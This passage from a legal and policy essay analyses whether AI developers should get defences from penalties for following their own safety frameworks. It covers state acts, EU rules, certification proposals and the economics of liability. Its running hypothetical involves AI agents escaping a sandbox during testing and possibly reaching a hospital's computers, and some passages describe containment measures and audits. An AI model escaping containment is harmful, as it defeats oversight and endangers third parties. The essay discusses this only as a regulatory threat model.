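The three state acts contain no general safe harbor, but each excuses some false statements about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act use the same words to exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." California added this exception and cut the maximum penalty by amendment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

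A developer needs both good faith and reasonableness to qualify for the exception. Suppose it announces that no agent has ever escaped from its sandbox. If it checked carefully but missed a well-hidden escape, the exception should protect it. If it believed the claim but never checked, its belief was honest but probably not reasonable.

The exception applies only to statements. In its dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI relied on its own reading of an ambiguous rule in its framework. If a court rejected that reading but found it reasonable and honest, OpenAI could avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for failing to comply. This distinction is sensible because developers would publish less if every honest error could lead to a penalty, while excusing the conduct as well would weaken the duty to comply.

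Following a framework also doesn't excuse a developer from other laws, which all three acts leave in place. New York's act specifically allows a developer to argue that someone else caused the harm, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. In California, the other laws matter for the case against OpenAI. The state's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999) that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that another statute clearly permits. But a statute doesn't create this safe harbor merely by failing to forbid something, and OpenAI would struggle to show that SB 53 clearly permits dangerous tests.

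### Following a federal standard instead

The state acts would also let a developer replace some state duties with federal ones. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal standard complies with the state's incident-reporting section "to the extent that" it meets that standard, and violates state law if it doesn't. This lets a state penalize a developer for not following federal guidance that would otherwise be voluntary.

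The *Reporting* section of New York's act (New York State Senate, 2026) takes the same approach, but also requires the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports. Both states still require the developer to write and follow a framework.

Illinois goes further by letting a federal standard replace its whole act, so it requires more of that standard. The standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act's and require independent audits at least as demanding.

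These clauses prevent duplicate paperwork without excusing careless conduct. SB 3444 would have required only that a developer with a suitable protocol enter into a federal testing agreement. The state acts require the developer to keep meeting the federal standard and still let the state penalize a developer that doesn't.

### Europe's code of practice

Europe has tried a weaker form of protection. A provider that signs the code of practice gets no "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, but the Commission may count the provider's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission will focus on whether companies that adopt the code keep to it. Other companies must show by other means that they comply with the Act and report their measures to the AI Office, and they may have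 to answer more requests for information. Meta chose this route by refusing to sign.

The main benefit of signing the code is therefore an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission can still decide that a company's measures were inadequate, which makes the code much safer than SB 3444's shield. But the companies that sign may have some of the most dangerous models, so the "focus" should not be limited to checking whether they wrote the right documents.

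The AI Act gives a developer more protection for following a harmonized standard than for following commitments it has partly written itself. European standards bodies draft harmonized standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that meets one gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.

### California's proposal for private overseers

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. Under the bill, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to write safety standards, certify developers or models that met them, and withdraw certification from those that stopped meeting them. In an early version, certification gave a developer an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass in 2025.

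This would have solved one problem with SB 3444, because someone other than the developer would have judged the plan. Private overseers could also pay higher salaries than a state agency and update their standards faster than a legislature. But each developer would choose its own overseer, so an overseer that demanded a six-month delay might lose clients to one that didn't. An AI certifier whose approval could block a lawsuit would need at least as much independence as the randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat.

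Connecticut's legislature has since passed a milder version, HB 5222, which according to Transformer would set up a voluntary pilot programme for "Independent Verification Organizations" to assess AI systems. The pilot could show whether outside assessors find real problems before any state makes their approval a legal defence.

### What a defence can do for safety

The best argument for a defence is that it can encourage care by protecting careful developers from mistaken fines. In the containment example, taking care no longer saves a developer money once courts fine careful developers more than 12.5% of the time. The table shows what happens at a rate of 15%.

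| Rule | Expected cost of buying the containment | Expected cost of skipping it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines, with no mistakes | $50 million | $100 million | Buys it |
| Fines, with a 15% chance of a mistaken fine | $110 million | $100 million | Skips it |
| The same, with a defence for developers that buy it | $50 million | $100 million | Buys it |
| The same, with a defence for following a plan that omits it | $50 million | Nothing | Skips it |

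The last two rows differ only in whether the plan requires the containment. A defence for following the plan restores the developer's reason to take a good precaution if the plan requires it, but removes that reason completely if the plan is weak.

A defence could also make safety plans more specific. SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their promises but offers little reward for making them, so cautious lawyers will advise vague ones. If only detailed plans earned protection, lawyers might recommend committing to specific staffing levels and test procedures that outsiders could check. Developers might also share more about their weaknesses if admitting them didn't automatically help the state's case, although leniency for developers that report themselves can achieve some of this.

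Economists have mostly worried about precautions that aren't written into any rule or plan. In his comparison of liability and regulation, Shavell argued that obeying a regulation should not generally free a company from liability. If it did, no company would do more than the regulation required, even though some should, because regulators don't know every company's circumstances. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson concluded that companies may take too little care when they are unsure how a court will judge them, and that a regulatory minimum can correct this while liability still applies above it.

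Suppose the developer knows of another safety measure that isn't in its approved plan, costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm. The developer has a defence against fines whether or not it adopts the measure, so only liability can give it a reason to pay for it. Assume that it must compensate anyone it harms, up to its $20 billion in assets.

If the harm would come from $1 billion accidents, the measure saves the developer $30 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. If the harm would come from a $100 billion accident, the developer could pay only a fifth of the damages. The measure then saves the developer only $6 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

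Protecting developers from penalties for following a safety plan is least risky when the right precautions are well known and liability still gives developers a reason to take care. It is riskiest when the danger is new and could bankrupt the developer, because the plan probably omits something important and nothing else gives the developer enough reason to add it. No developer should be protected from both penalties and liability for the same danger, since it would then have no legal reason to do more than its plan requires.

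### Paper compliance

Developers write their own safety plans under all three state acts, which already makes those acts weak. If following the plan also blocked other claims, a developer would have more legal protection than if the act had never existed.

A company can also follow a plan in form only, holding every meeting and signing every form while its engineers work around the safeguards the forms describe. It could also staff the night shift only during the week of an audit, much as the Bosley Mill company allegedly cleaned up before inspections. Checking documents would not reveal this, so a court would need logs and testimony before it accepted the defence.

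Plans also go out of date. A sandbox that contained last year's agents may not contain this year's, and the people who approved the plan may not know that the models have changed. Michigan's immunity at least depended on a government agency having examined the particular drug, whereas SB 3444 would have protected a model even if no official had examined it.

### When would a defence be justified?

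Protecting a developer from penalties for following a safety plan is easiest to justify when someone independent of the developer has set the plan's minimum requirements. Regulators could set these without knowing how to make a powerful model safe, by starting with precautions whose value is already clear, such as disconnecting dangerous tests from the internet and having someone read the alerts at all hours. A developer that took these steps would have a defence against the charge that it should have done more to stop AI agents from escaping, but not against the charge that it should have done more about biological weapons.

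The developer should have to prove that it followed the plan, because it has the logs. An affirmative defence therefore fits better than a presumption. The Texas rule for manufacturers includes a useful limit: a company that hides relevant information loses its protection. A developer should also lose protection if it knew, or should have known, that the plan was failing. If an engineer warned of a leak, the company would then have to act even if its approved plan listed the sandbox as secure. Approval should expire after a year or so, or when the developer trains a substantially more capable model.

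The defence should cover only penalties. Developers want protection from penalties for past decisions they couldn't have known were wrong, but an injunction concerns what they do next. A court should still be able to stop a dangerous test that complies with an outdated plan, and anyone the test injures should still be able to sue.

The developer in the 40-day test would fail these conditions. It would owe no penalty if it had instead staffed every shift, met the approved standard and received no warnings, and the agents had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. It would still have to fix the flaw before relying on the defence again. If the agents had reached a hospital's computers, the hospital could still claim compensation.

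Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow their frameworks, which is part of what such a defence requires. The legislature would still have to decide what a framework must contain before following one could justify protection.
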